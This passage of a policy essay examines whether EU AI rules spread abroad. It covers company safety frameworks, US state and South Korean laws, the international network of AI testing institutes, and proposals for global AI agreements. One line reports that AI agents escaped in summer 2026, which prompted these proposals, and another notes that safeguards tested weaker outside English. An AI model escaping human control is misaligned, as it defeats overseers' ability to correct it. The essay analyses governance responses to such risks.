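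After the EU required new phones to use USB-C, Apple changed the socket on its new iPhones worldwide because making two versions was not worth the extra effort. Bradford calls this the *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products even though other countries' laws stay the same. It can lead to the *de jure* effect, in which other countries change their laws, because a company that already meets EU rules may want its government to impose the same costs on its rivals at home.

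Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected both effects for parts of the AI Act, and thought the *de facto* effect most likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that prediction properly yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

They also argued that the effect depends on the cost of making a separate product for Europe. This helps in judging the later rules on general-purpose models. Training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a duty that changes how a company trains or tests a model is likely to have effects everywhere. A label, a consent screen or a document for the AI Office is cheap to provide in Europe alone. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for some duties in the AI Act and almost absent for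 others.

Of Bradford's conditions, regulatory capacity is probably the one the EU meets least well. The AI Office's safety unit is small, so companies have less reason to redesign a product for a regulator that may not have time to check it.

### What companies have done

Most leading developers now have a safety framework like the one the EU's Code of Practice requires, but several wrote theirs before the Code. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish such documents. The final Code appeared in July 2025, and researchers had already found that company documents contained precedents for most of the safety measures in a draft. The worldwide use of these frameworks is poor evidence of a Brussels effect, because the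 EU mostly wrote down what leading companies already did or had promised to do.

A practice that appeared in the Code before it appeared in companies' worldwide policies would be better evidence. One possible example is harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, which Google DeepMind added to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced the change, but the company presented it as a result of its own research. OpenAI had done the opposite in April 2025, removing persuasion from the main risks in its framework.

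The *de facto* effect fails for a product when a company withholds it from the EU. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that denies people living in the EU and companies based there the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta found it easier to exclude the EU than to change the model or its terms for everyone.

The Centre for the Governance of AI put the share of model releases delayed or withheld in the EU at only 11%. That shows Europe is still an attractive market, but not that companies changed their models to enter it. Before August 2026, a company could have released a model on time without complying fully, because it did not yet risk a fine.

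Some delays to AI releases in the EU have causes other than the AI Act. When Apple held back several AI features in the EU in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A company may also blame regulation for a delay that has other causes, since this puts pressure on legislators.

There is therefore little evidence so far of a *de facto* effect on frontier models. The best test will come if the AI Office makes a developer do something it had not planned, such as fix a weakness found in an official evaluation. If the developer then fixes the model everywhere, the EU will have caused the change.

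### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires safety frameworks and incident reports, as the EU's rules do, but American policy and company practice explain most of the likeness. California's legislators had introduced an earlier bill on frontier models in February 2024, before the AI Act was final. Their compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, while the EU's is 10^25. They also wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks standard practice.

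The EU may still have made California's SB 53 easier to pass. A company that already has to write a framework for the AI Office loses little if California requires one too, and it may welcome a law that binds its competitors. This is how Bradford expects the *de facto* effect to lead to the *de jure* one. Anthropic, which had signed the EU Code, supported SB 53. But it had published its own framework two years earlier, so its support does not prove that EU rules were the reason.

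New York's closest model for its frontier AI law was California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Any European influence on New York was probably indirect.

South Korea is a better candidate for the *de jure* effect. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's Act entered into force, and the law took effect in January 2026. The Korean law's "high-impact" category covers many of the same uses as the EU's high-risk list, including hiring, loans and medical devices. It also requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. But Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years, so the idea did not have to come from the EU.

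They also left out much of what makes the EU law strict. South Korea has no comparable list of banned practices, and its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Its compute threshold, like California's, is 10^26 operations, the figure used in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, found that the EU and countries including the United States, China, India and Brazil are adopting "complementary approaches" to the most severe AI risks, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). This does not establish that rules spread from one place to another, because complementary approaches need not be alike, and similar policies may be separate responses to the same AI models.

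### Institutes on the British model

Governments copied AISI sooner than they copied the AI Act. Japan and Singapore set up AI safety institutes in 2024, followed by South Korea and Canada that November. The United States announced its own at almost the same time as Britain, so the two are better seen as a joint start than as one country copying the other.

An institute without legal powers is easier to copy than a law, because a government can set one up with a budget and a few dozen specialists. AISI's access to unreleased models is harder to copy, because it depends on the institute's staff and its relationships with a handful of companies. An institute with less to offer may be able to test only models that are already public.

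The institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were nine countries and the EU, represented by the AI Office. Britain later removed the word "safety" from its institute's name, and so did the United States, whose institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the narrower job of working out how to test AI, which governments can probably agree on more easily than how safe AI should be.

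The joint tests fit that narrower job. In the first, in 2024, members tested the same open-weight model and compared methods, because small differences in how a laboratory runs a test can change the score. In the second, they tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, in 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, cyber-attacks and leaks of sensitive information. They also found that when one AI model graded another, people still needed to check the results.

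These exercises improved testing methods but did not judge whether a model was fit for release. The methods are still useful to regulators, because if British and Japanese testers use the same one, the AI Office can compare their results with a company's own. However, the network cannot make a developer provide a model, and neither can most of its members.

### What pulls the rules apart

The strongest opposition to international rules comes from the US government. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). He has also called existential risks from AI a "hoax", as Uuk notes. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at a November meeting in Shenzhen with China's president,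 Xi Jinping, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

But the US government has not rejected all international arrangements, and it seems less opposed to common standards in general than to standards it does not control. After a G7 lunch with AI executives in June, PYMNTS described a proposed American-led coalition that would supervise access to the most powerful models and exclude China, and compared it to "a kind of NATO for AI". The United States also wants to expand Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security pact. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate.

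The US federal government has also tried to limit AI rules at home. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Members of Congress have since proposed three major bills on frontier AI. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

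The risk of trade retaliation gives the EU a reason to enforce the AI Act cautiously. Trump has already threatened to retaliate over a fine on Google under another EU law. If European governments expect tariffs in return for strict enforcement, the size of the EU market gives the Commission less power over American companies than Bradford's theory suggests. The theory is mainly about what companies will do to keep access to a market, and less about what their government may do for them.

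European leaders are also worried about competitiveness. Their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin in November, dealt largely with investment. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports plans for seven large computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion. Uuk's summary of a New York Times investigation describes the AI Act as a former blueprint that has become a "cautionary tale", slowed by fears about competitiveness and by the delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission hesitated over further rules partly because it feared that other countries would not follow, so its doubts about the Brussels effect made it less likely to write strict ones.

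### Proposals for common rules

The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to several attempts to agree on rules directly, without waiting for one place's rules to spread to others.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main supporters | Opponents and absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland–Norway call | Explore an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds | 20 countries at launch, and the Commission's president | The US rejects global control of AI; China and Britain not among the first signatories |
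| Technology Stability Board | Set common standards for AI safety and reliability | Canada, and civil society groups in Europe | At odds with US policy |
| EU's proposed global pact | Agree on AI rules through the G7, G20 and UN | The Commission | Trump's government |
| Manchester Compact | Commit countries to human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks | The British government | At odds with US policy if it amounts to regulation |
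| Convention on AI safety | Create an international agreement, with terms still to be settled | The House of Commons business committee | At odds with US policy |

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a one-page statement with no legal force. Its supporters, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 supporting countries a day after the statement was published, one more than on the original list, which remained open to others.

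The call is also for countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That access may be necessary to win support outside the richest countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations for a UN dialogue on AI that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others put safety first. A proposal with only restrictions would therefore appeal less to governments than to the experts who advise them.

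Canada's idea came partly from OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to Hemmadi (2026), Altman used the G7 lunch in June to propose a forum for setting standards, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created that board after the financial crisis, and Carney used to chair it. Its members agree on standards for banks and markets and review each other's progress, but national authorities enforce the standards. A similar board for AI could co-ordinate the AI Office and AISI without replacing either. It would have less to co-ordinate in a country with no AI regulator.

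Companies that help to write standards may write weak ones. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal only if governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the results. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said a global tech stability board was urgently needed (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). In September he had been less clear about whether Canada was leading the effort.

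Citing the Financial Times, Uuk reports that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU hoped a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a global pact more likely. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said working with Congress would take time. If the EU wants a treaty, Congress's cooperation would not be enough, because Congress cannot join one without the president. Congress could more realistically pass a law with requirements similar to the EU's, but Trump could veto it.

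Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to reach an international agreement before it passes a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the government's plan, the Manchester Compact. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants both a domestic law and a convention, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention in 2027. A convention is usually a binding treaty, while a compact may be only a political promise, so the two could differ greatly in force even if they covered the same subjects.

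Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this work but needs the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better place to reach them than a group of like-minded countries. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could block an agreement or weaken it until it required very little.

A smaller group of nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, has already agreed to more in a declaration signed in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control,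 even during training and internal use. The voluntary declaration is clearer on this point than the AI Act, whose application to internal testing is still disputed.

The US government did not sign, but three of the most important American companies did. Companies can therefore accept common standards that their government rejects. But the White House could quickly interfere with such promises, as it showed in September when it asked the companies to withhold models from AISI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

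Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. EU leaders plan to discuss AI governance again in February 2027. A declaration on shared testing methods could be ready by Guterres's deadline because the network of institutes has already done some of the work. A treaty with inspections would almost certainly take longer, and unless the United States and China joined, it would not cover the countries that produce most frontier models.
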